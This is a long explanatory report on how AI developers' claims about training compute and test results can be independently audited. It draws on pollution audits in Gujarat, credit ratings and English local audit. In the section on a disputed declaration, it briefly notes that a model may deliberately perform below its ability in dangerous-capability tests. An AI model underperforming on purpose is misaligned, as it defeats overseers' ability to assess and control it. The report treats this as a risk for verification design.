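# Independent verification of AI compute use and evaluation results: who chooses the auditors, and how they can be trusted

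## The claims, the parties and the problem of choosing an auditor

Independent verification of AI claims means that someone outside a developer's control checks whether the developer's statements about its own systems are true. The most common statements are about how much computing power went into training a model and how the model did in tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need a reliable way to find out whether a developer has the safeguards it promises.

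A developer can publish its own figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists self-reported test results among the arrangements that could be ready within a year, but says they provide very little confidence on their own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise says that outside checks are still needed when developers self-report.

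Someone has to choose the outside auditor. Rivals will suspect an auditor chosen by the developer of being too friendly, while the developer will suspect one chosen by a rival of being hostile, and fear that the auditor may find fault where there is none or pass trade secrets to the rival. Financial auditors, arbitrators and weapons inspectors have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, and many of the proposals for AI borrow from them.

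### What a developer declares

A large AI model is a file of numbers (its weights) that a program uses to turn an input into an output. In a training run, the developer feeds the program enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The first and usually longest stage is pre-training. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good attempts. Brundage and colleagues note that this second stage has grown in relative importance. A declared compute figure is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states which stages it covers.

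Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. If a chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, a thousand of them would complete a run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) in 3 x 10^24 / (1,000 x 4 x 10^14) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

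An evaluation is a test of the finished model or of a version saved during training. A capability evaluation sets the model tasks and scores its answers, for instance to see whether it can write software that breaks into a computer network. A safety evaluation, in the narrower sense, tests how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests or misleads its user. A low score on a test for a dangerous capability is very weak evidence that the model lacks that capability unless the testers made a real effort to bring it out. This effort, called elicitation, covers prompts, tools, time and sometimes extra training.

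A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer runs the file, such as the finished weights, through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. Changing one digit in the file changes the code, and nobody can in practice work back from the code to the file or build a second file with the same code. The developer publishes the code on the day training ends and keeps the weights secret. Months later, an evaluator computes the code again from the model being tested and checks that it matches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as a way to show that the model in training, testing and public use is the same. It estimates that this will take one to four years to be ready if the hashing takes place inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of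 a chip that the machine's owner cannot interfere with. The commitment rules out a later swap but does not prove that the developer committed to the right file in the first place.

### Five roles

People commonly use "the client" for whoever orders an audit, whoever picks the auditor and whoever pays. When the parties distrust each other, it helps to keep these three roles separate.

The audited party is the organisation whose claims the auditor checks, here usually the developer. The commissioning party orders the audit and sets its scope. The appointer chooses the auditor, and the payer funds the work. The relying party acts on the finding, and might be a regulator deciding on a licence, an insurer setting a premium, or a rival state deciding whether to keep honouring an agreement.

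The accounting profession has a coarser scheme. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes assurance work as a relationship between three parties: the responsible party, the users and the practitioner who does the checking. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, adds the "engaging party", who takes the practitioner on, and the "measurer or evaluator", who produced the figure being checked. It has no separate term for whoever pays, or for whoever picks the auditor on someone else's behalf.

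Each of these roles gives its holder a way to influence the audit. A commissioning party can order a check of one declared training run and leave a second run out of the scope, in which case even an honest auditor will report nothing about the second. An appointer can choose a person known to be lenient or hostile. A payer can decline to renew the auditor's contract. The audited party also has influence, because it controls access to the model. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators who want to see the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them the invitation, and that pressure can exist even where the developer pays them nothing.

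### Independent of whom?

*Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines independence as the freedom of one person or organisation from the control or authority of another. Calling an auditor independent is therefore incomplete without naming the other party, because the same auditor can be independent of one party but not of another.

| Role | A company hires its own evaluator | Two rival states under an agreement |
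|---|---|---|
| Audited party | The developer | A developer in state A, and state A as signatory |
| Commissioning party | The developer | Both states, through the agreement |
| Appointer | The developer | State A, state B, both together, or a standing body |
| Payer | The developer | Whoever the agreement names |
| Relying party | Customers, insurers, regulators | State B |

In the company's case, outsiders all want to know whether the evaluator is independent of the developer. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which is stricter than common usage, an external body's work counts as "first-party" assessment if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. That puts it in the same class as the provider checking itself; the standard's example is an internal audit carried out by an outside consultant. Payment alone need not amount to control, which depends more on who can narrow the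 questions, stop the test early or withhold the report. Brundage and colleagues find that developers today have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

Suppose the same developer is in state A, and state B relies on the answer. A government institute in state A may be entirely independent of the developer, and the developer's customers at home might accept it, but state B will not, because the institute answers to state A. Inspectors from state B are independent of both the developer and state A, but state A will object that they answer to state B. In ISO/IEC terms, these inspectors' work would be "second-party" assessment, which is done by anyone who has a user's interest in what is being assessed or is controlled by someone who does. The standard also puts regulators in this class. Only a body that is independent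 of the provider and has no user interest counts as a third party.

Baker and colleagues call the two sides the Prover and the Verifier, and allow the Verifier to be either a government body or a third party. Arms control has used both arrangements. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear commitments for its member states. AI may not have a third-party verifier for some time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a case for building checks into chips when there is no third party that everyone trusts.

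### Verification, evaluation and transparency

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and give a training compute figure as one example. The ISO/IEC definition applies verification to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained, and "validation" to the plausibility of claims about future use. Under this definition, an auditor can verify that a model scored 12 percent on a given test last March, but not that it will be safe in a hospital next year.

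In evaluation against a standard, by contrast, the auditor compares a developer's conduct with a requirement, for example that it test every model before release with a certain strength of elicitation. A developer's claim can be true even if the conduct behind it is poor. Baker and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing false declarations from honest declarations of something the rules forbid. They also warn that a rule such as "fewer than X FLOP" may fail to capture the harm its drafters had in mind, however well inspectors enforce it.

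"Evaluation" and "verification" are easy to confuse, because the result of a developer's evaluation of its model becomes a claim for somebody else to verify. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the auditor checks a measurement that another party made, while in a direct engagement the auditor makes the measurement. Most outside work on advanced models has so far been closer to direct engagement. Brundage and colleagues say this is because developers have seldom stated their safety claims precisely enough for anyone to confirm or refute them.

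Transparency, finally, means publishing the information and letting readers judge. It costs little and avoids disputes over who appoints the auditor. But its use is limited, because the most telling evidence about a training run includes the weights, code and data, which are the developer's most valuable property, and some test details could help someone misuse the model. Between states, the limits are tighter still, because even the location or capacity of a data centre can reveal something strategically sensitive, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. An auditor can examine the secret evidence and report only a conclusion, but everyone else then depends on how the auditor was chosen.

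### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor can pass a false claim or reject a true one. The PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, calls these risks "incorrect acceptance" and "incorrect rejection" in *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling.

The relying party mostly fears incorrect acceptance. If state B accepts a false figure, it holds back its own developers while its rival gets ahead. The honest audited party mostly fears incorrect rejection, because it could lose a licence or a contract, or face months of delay, over something it did not do. Each error can also harm the other party. An honest developer suffers when an auditor passes a competitor's false claim, and a state that wrongly accuses its partner may wreck an agreement it wanted to keep. A cheat, however, hopes for incorrect acceptance, and a rival may see an advantage in incorrect rejection, which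 is the main reason a developer hesitates to admit an auditor chosen by the rival.

The accounting standards favor the relying party. IAASB defines "engagement risk" as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning misstated by enough to influence the decisions of the people who use it. The term therefore covers accepting a false claim but not rejecting a true one. A developer facing an auditor sent by its opponents would want the contract to cover both errors.

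With evidence of a given quality, an auditor can accept fewer false declarations only by rejecting more true ones. Suppose her measurement of a run's compute can be off by up to a fifth in either direction, and the developer declares 3 x 10^24 FLOP. If the declaration is true, she may read anything from 2.4 to 3.6 x 10^24. If she rejects every reading above 3.2 x 10^24, she will sometimes reject an honest declaration. If she accepts every reading up to 3.6 x 10^24, a developer that really used 4 x 10^24 has a fair chance of passing, because her reading could be as low as 3.2 x 10^24. More accurate measurements would reduce both risks.

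The share of declarations that are false also matters. If 10 of 200 declarations are false, and an auditor correctly judges 90 percent of both the true and the false ones, she rejects 9 of the false declarations and 19 of the 190 true ones. So 19 of her 28 rejections fall on honest developers, which is a poor record for the audited parties. A relying party may still be satisfied, since only 1 of the 172 declarations she passes is false, but not if that one concerns a weapon.

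An auditor can give answers other than yes or no. Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner who cannot obtain enough assurance must disclaim a conclusion, or withdraw where the law allows it, if a qualified conclusion would be inadequate. For ambiguous findings between states, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary pauses of computing clusters or partial penalties. But a party that is cheating can create ambiguity by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, meaning that it counts as evidence against the party that refused.

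### A disputed declaration

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 3 x 10^24 FLOP and that the model failed a test for a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through building a biological weapon. A rival company or state doubts both claims.

The compute figure could be wrong because the developer understated the operations or left out the reinforcement learning. It could also be correct but misleading, because the developer did a second run elsewhere and never declared it. This is why the IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, and why checking for undeclared computing is half the task in the scheme of Baker and colleagues. They add that a determined cheat will choose whichever violation is least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false figure 95 times in 100 but a hidden run only 20 times in 100, the cheat will hide a run, and the whole arrangement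 has about a 20 percent chance of catching it. They acknowledge that this rule is rough, because a cheat might also spread small violations over several places. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors can check much of this yet, because compute accounting is technically hard, and they expect people to take such claims on trust in audits at the lower levels of assurance.

The test result raises other doubts. The developer may have tested a weaker model than the one it trained, or trained the model further after the test. A commitment to the weights would help with both problems. It would not help if the testers barely tried, or if they chose a test that was too easy to fail meaningfully or too narrow to catch the danger. Nor would it help if the model performed below its ability, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable.

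To settle these doubts, an auditor would have to see records, machines and weights that the developer shows to almost nobody. The developer proposes a testing firm it has worked with before, and the rival proposes its own engineers. Each has a sound objection to the other's candidate that is unrelated to the candidate's competence.

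## What independence means and what payment does to it

The developer and its rival each question the independence of the other's candidate. The ISO/IEC definition of independence, freedom from another's control or authority, rules out an auditor who takes orders from the developer. It deals less well with an auditor who takes no orders but hopes the developer will hire her again next year.

Accountants use a broader idea of independence, with two parts. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects her conclusion. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all her ties would have no good reason to doubt that she is independent in fact. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer but still reports a damning result is independent in fact but not in appearance. The reverse is true of an evaluator who has no visible ties but has secretly taken a bribe.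 A rival state cannot know what influenced an auditor's conclusion and has to judge by appearance, so most rules on independence deal with ties that outsiders can check.

The fee is an auditor's most obvious tie to the client, especially when the client pays it only for a favorable report. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay, which required clients to pay for ratings upfront. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) includes the agreement in a short list of attempts to make auditors more independent. Upfront payment helps within a single contract, but the agency still wants the client's next contract. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator testified in favor of making companies change their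 auditors regularly, which would have limited this repeat business, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not include that requirement. The Act did restrict the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, since a consulting contract can be worth more than the audit.

An auditor who owns shares in the client stands to lose money directly from a bad finding. An auditor who hopes to work there later has a similar incentive to avoid one, but that is harder for outsiders to see. AI evaluators have a further tie to the developer, even if they charge nothing, because they need access to its models.

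### The case against letting the audited party choose and pay

If the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, the argument goes, lenient auditors win more work than strict ones and are rarely caught. Strict auditors either soften or lose their clients, so reports become more lenient over the years.

Reputation can offset the advantage lenient auditors have in winning work, because a client who wants other people to believe a report has reason to avoid an auditor known to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But a plant that needs a signed report only to satisfy a rule has no reason to pay extra for a believable one. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees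 (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Clients and investors can sue a lenient auditor, and regulators can strike one off. But penalties for false measurements deter few people if nobody repeats the measurements. In Gujarat the penalties were severe, since the state's pollution board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void the auditor's reports for other plants. But the board thought the reports so unreliable that its review of them was mostly a formality.

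Professional norms might still stop the drift, because many auditors would refuse to sign a report they knew to be false. But Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, which means that an auditor may lean toward the client without deciding to. The market can also drift even if every auditor stays as honest as before. If half of all clients start with strict auditors, and a tenth of the strict auditors' clients move to lenient ones each year, the strict auditors have about 17 percent of the market after ten years.

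### When honesty pays

An inequality makes the argument easier to test. Suppose an auditor has found a violation and is deciding whether to report it. Let F be the future business that she loses by reporting it, q the chance that someone catches her if she leaves it out, and L what she loses if that happens, including fines, her license and her other clients. Leaving out the violation saves her F and costs her qL on average. Honesty therefore pays when

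qL > F.

If F is 2 and L is 5, in any unit of money, an auditor earns more by being honest only when q, the chance that someone will expose a lenient report, is above 40 percent. Few auditors face a chance that high. If someone other than the client chooses the auditor, F falls close to zero. At F = 0.1, with L still at 5, the threshold drops to 2 percent.

Reputation, liability and professional norms can all reduce the incentive to lie. A reputation for accuracy lowers F, and could make it negative if honest auditors win more business than they lose. Liability raises L. Norms give the auditor a reason not to lie even if nobody would catch her.

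The inequality leaves out two incentives to cheat. An auditor who invents her readings saves the cost c of taking them, and a client may offer her a bribe b. With these included, honesty is more profitable when qL > F + c + b. If F is zero, L is 5, and c and b add up to 1, q has to be above 0.2. So taking the choice of auditor away from the client does not help much if nobody checks the auditor's work.

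The same reasoning applies to an auditor who works for the developer's opponents. F is then the business she would lose by clearing the developer, and she is tempted to make a false accusation.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when these incentives change, using pollution audits in Gujarat. In 1995 farmers there sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. An audit team visited each plant in three seasons a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the pollution board. The plant hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the court limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running. Before the study started, regulators, auditors and plants all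 told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

The researchers took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have a private audit. They put 233 at random into a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The reformed scheme had these parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
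- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised. Plants outside the scheme reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit. These colleges audited only a more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
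- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants outside the scheme, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

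| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors passed beyond what back-checks supported, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |

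The figures of 29 and 5 are shares of pollution readings, though people often quote them as shares of plants. The comparison for a single pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, comes closer to counting plants. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks showed 59 percent over.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making numbers up. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit, while the back-check readings were spread widely on both sides of it. Plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their cleaning equipment harder that day, whereas back-checks came unannounced. That could explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings, but not why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

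Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed scheme. This is strong evidence that the scheme did not simply attract more honest people. When the researchers compared these firms' readings with back-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

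The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely high readings at plants outside the scheme account for part of the difference between the groups. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

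The pattern fits the way the board punished plants. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the effect of each one alone is unknown. They say the sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work despite the back-checks. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing numbers.

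The inequality leads to the same conclusion. If a back-check always exposes a false reading and one reading in five is checked, q is 0.2 for a single lie. With L at 5, the expected loss is 1. That is too little to deter the lie when F is 2, but it is enough when F is zero, provided the fee covers the cost of the work and the plant offers no bribe. An auditor who lies at ten plants, with a one in five chance of a check at each, has an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once.

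Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, give weaker evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when the accuracy bonus began. Outside the scheme, where auditors had not expected back-checks, their reports became more accurate just after one of their plants received one. The higher fee probably did little by itself, because it brought auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the going rate, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more.

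*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote for their funder, also gives early results from a second experiment. Retired officials visited a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which roughly doubled inspections from two to four a year. They found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The team attributed this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a punishment.

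### What Gujarat did next

The pollution board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012 but then waited three years for the High Court, which had created the audit system and had to agree to any change, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development policy and had paid for the study. Since 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random, and neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The plant still pays the auditor, as J-PAL notes, but at a fixed price. A notice from the compliance company Simpliance, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), indicates that random assignment was still in use for the 2020-21 audits.

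Gujarat did not carry the experiment's back-checks over into policy. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and that no outside experts were going to the plants to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. Gujarat had therefore reduced F and left q much as it was, a combination that the experiment did not test.

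CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's state auditor, reviews 26 of Gujarat's environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. Air readings in the audits did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the audit reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme. Its review was small, though, and does not show whether the mismatched readings were too low. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2010 comparison with back-checks, so it is not known whether random assignment has kept auditors honest without them.

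Other states studied the Gujarat model. Two of them, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of it, but neither had changed its rules by 2019. In 2025 the national government introduced Environment Audit Rules that bar auditors from having financial or other relationships with the companies they audit, or a history of selling them other services. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that comes from who pays the auditor. It also reports that companies may hire auditors themselves or have the authorities assign them. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, says auditors are assigned at random. It adds that a government official's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's. This limits the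 damage a lenient auditor can do, but it makes the result depend on whether the official can be trusted.

### Credit ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging issuers, the companies and governments whose bonds they rate. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

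More recent comparisons support the same conclusion. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the inequality predicts when F rises. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that brought in business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

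*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, a third large agency, gained ground, the ratings of the two older agencies went up and became worse at predicting default. Investors could turn to the most accurate agency, but when the issuer chooses who rates it, a new competitor gives it another option, and F rises. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can give auditors better reasons to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

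Western brands often send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the brand or the factory pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when an auditor had been to that factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. The researchers did not assign payers at random, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in ways the data do not capture. The researchers also had no back-checks to show how many violations an auditor had missed. The Gujarat evidence is better on both counts.

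### How much of this carries over to AI

The Gujarat results depended on back-checkers testing the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods. A test for a dangerous capability is harder to repeat in this way, because two competent teams can get different scores from the same model if one makes a better effort at elicitation. An evaluator who passed a dangerous model could say that she had tried and failed to elicit the capability, and this would be hard to disprove, so q is small. An accuracy bonus could backfire, because an evaluator who was more thorough than the back-checker would lose money for it. Training compute is more like the pollutants, because two people can measure it independently, at least in principle.

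AI also has far fewer auditors and clients. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were active, and a team working at its limit lost a fifteenth of its work if it lost one plant. An evaluator with three developers as equal clients would lose a third of its income if it lost one, so F is large from the start. L is less certain. If only three evaluators can do the work, a regulator that strikes one off loses a third of its checking capacity, and the evaluators know it will hesitate. In Gujarat, the crowding of readings just under the limit was visible because there were hundreds of readings. A handful of evaluations a year would not reveal a pattern like that.

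Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations in some respects. A few agencies dominate, and a rating is a judgment about the future. But borrowers default often enough for researchers to find out which ratings were too generous. A model that an evaluator wrongly passed as safe may cause no visible harm for years, or ever, which makes it hard for evaluators to build a reputation for accuracy.

The factory audits suggest that it would help if a customer or insurer, rather than the developer, paid for an evaluation, although a customer that already relies on the model may not want bad news either. How long an evaluator should stay with one developer is harder to settle. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. But in the factories, auditors who returned to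 a factory reported fewer violations.

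## Ways of appointing and checking an auditor

Gujarat assigned auditors to plants by lottery instead of letting the plants choose them. Other ways of appointing an auditor all leave somebody in control of who is eligible, who gets the job and what it pays. A party that wants a friendly auditor will try to influence whoever has that control.

### Choice by the audited party

The mildest reform lets the audited party keep choosing its auditor but requires it to disclose how it chose. Credit ratings in the United States come close to this, since the issuer who pays for a rating usually also chooses the agency. The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade body for firms that bundle loans into bonds, acknowledges this conflict of interest in *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets*, but argues that disclosure and supervision can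 manage it.

A bond issuer can ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, a practice known as ratings shopping. McGarrity (2021), in *Testimony of Amy Copeland McGarrity*, wants the SEC, the American securities regulator, to make issuers of bonds backed by bundled loans name the agencies they did not choose. She runs the investments of Colorado's public pension fund and chaired an SEC advisory subcommittee on ratings. An equivalent rule for AI would make a developer list every evaluator that had tested its model, including those whose reports it never published. The rule would miss an evaluator whom the developer approached informally and dropped before testing began.

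McGarrity's subcommittee also proposed that bondholders vote periodically on their confidence in the issuer's agency, as shareholders do on a company's auditor. Bondholders could reject an agency but not choose its replacement.

Auditors who were not hired can also act as a check if they can see the evidence. Under an SEC rule, the issuer of a structured product (a bond backed by a pool of loans) must post the information it gives its hired credit rating agency on a website, where other agencies can use it to produce their own ratings. The rule has had little effect. According to McGarrity, investors would not pay for the extra ratings, issuers had no reason to meet agencies they had not hired, and the agencies feared lawsuits over unpaid work.

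### Choice by a public body

A regulator or a public appointments office can choose the auditor and charge the audited party for the work. The auditor then has to please the public body to win the next job. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who does the auditing in nine regimes across high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of it where the possible harm was severe, the information sensitive and the claims expensive to verify. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms run the other tests under public oversight. They did not examine how well the audits worked.

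A developer can lobby the public body or offer its staff jobs. The body may also want a favourable report itself, for instance if its government hopes a national company will win the AI race. A rival state could not rely on the body in that case.

In English local government, the weakness has been late audits. Councils, police authorities and similar bodies can join a scheme in which Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a national body, appoints their auditors and sets the scale of fees. PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) records that auditors finished 12 percent of the audits for 2021/22 by the deadline, and 1 percent of those for 2022/23. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, says 918 opinions were overdue by September 2023 and blames problems in local audit rather than failings by councils.

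The government called the system "broken" in *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* (2026) and set "backstop dates" by which councils have to publish their accounts. An auditor who has not finished by then disclaims or qualifies the opinion. Lateness fell at once, and auditors reported on 92 percent of the 2024/25 accounts by the backstop. But according to PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026), 183 of 457 bodies received a clean opinion, while auditors disclaimed 188 opinions and qualified 43 because they had run out of time. Eichler (2026) reports in *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps* that the National Audit Office has disclaimed its opinion on the accounts of the whole British public sector for three years running because it cannot rely on the English local figures.

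Central appointment does not seem to be the cause of England's audit delays. By June 2024 auditors had completed 32 percent of England's 2022/23 audits, against 88 percent in Scotland and 91 percent in Wales, according to the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales also appoint the auditors, but they employ auditors of their own as well. PSAA can only appoint firms that are willing to do the work, and a ministerial statement of December 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), mentions the firms' limited capacity. Firms can also charge more when they are scarce. The Audit Reform Lab calculates that PSAA's fee scales rose by 238 percent in a single year, mostly because of higher basic prices rather than extra work.

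Parliament has now created a Local Audit Office, which will absorb PSAA's work. PSAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* lists managing the contracts and overseeing quality among the new office's duties, so the office will judge the work of auditors it appointed. An AI regulator with the power to appoint auditors would start with even fewer candidates than PSAA had. However, nothing in the English figures suggests that centrally appointed auditors are lenient. The standards require an auditor to disclaim an opinion when she has not seen enough evidence.

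### Assignment by lot

In a lottery, one body decides which auditors qualify for the pool, and the auditor for each job is drawn at random. This brings F, the business an auditor loses by reporting a violation, close to zero. But if 3 of the pool's 10 auditors are lenient, a developer still has a 30 percent chance of drawing one of them. If the developer may reject one name and draw again, its chance rises to 53 percent. Assigning two auditors to each job lowers the chance that both are lenient to about 7 percent. A patient developer would concentrate on influencing the entry rules to admit its friends and exclude its critics.

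The United States came close to assigning rating agencies in this way. Senate investigators, whom McGarrity quotes, found that over 90 percent of the top ratings given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board. The text, which the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints, worked as follows:

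- An issuer of a structured product would ask the board for its first rating, and could not ask an agency directly.
- The board would pick a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or some other published method. It could give more work to agencies with better records, but could not consider which agency the issuer preferred.
- The issuer would still pay, at a reasonable fee.
- Investors would hold a majority of the seats. Issuers and rating agencies would have at least one each, and at least one member would be independent.
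- An agency could turn down a job if it explained why in writing, and the SEC would publish the explanation.

The issuer could also buy more ratings elsewhere, provided everyone could tell which one the board had assigned. An issuer that disliked its assigned rating could get a more favorable one and show investors both. Investors did not necessarily want strict ratings either. McGarrity notes that some hold bonds that meet their funds' rules on paper but are known in the market to be riskier.

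Congress removed the board from the final law after an outcry from the rating industry, according to Dyess (2015) in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of July 2010, instead required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC could decide that no system was necessary, but if it set one up, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one.

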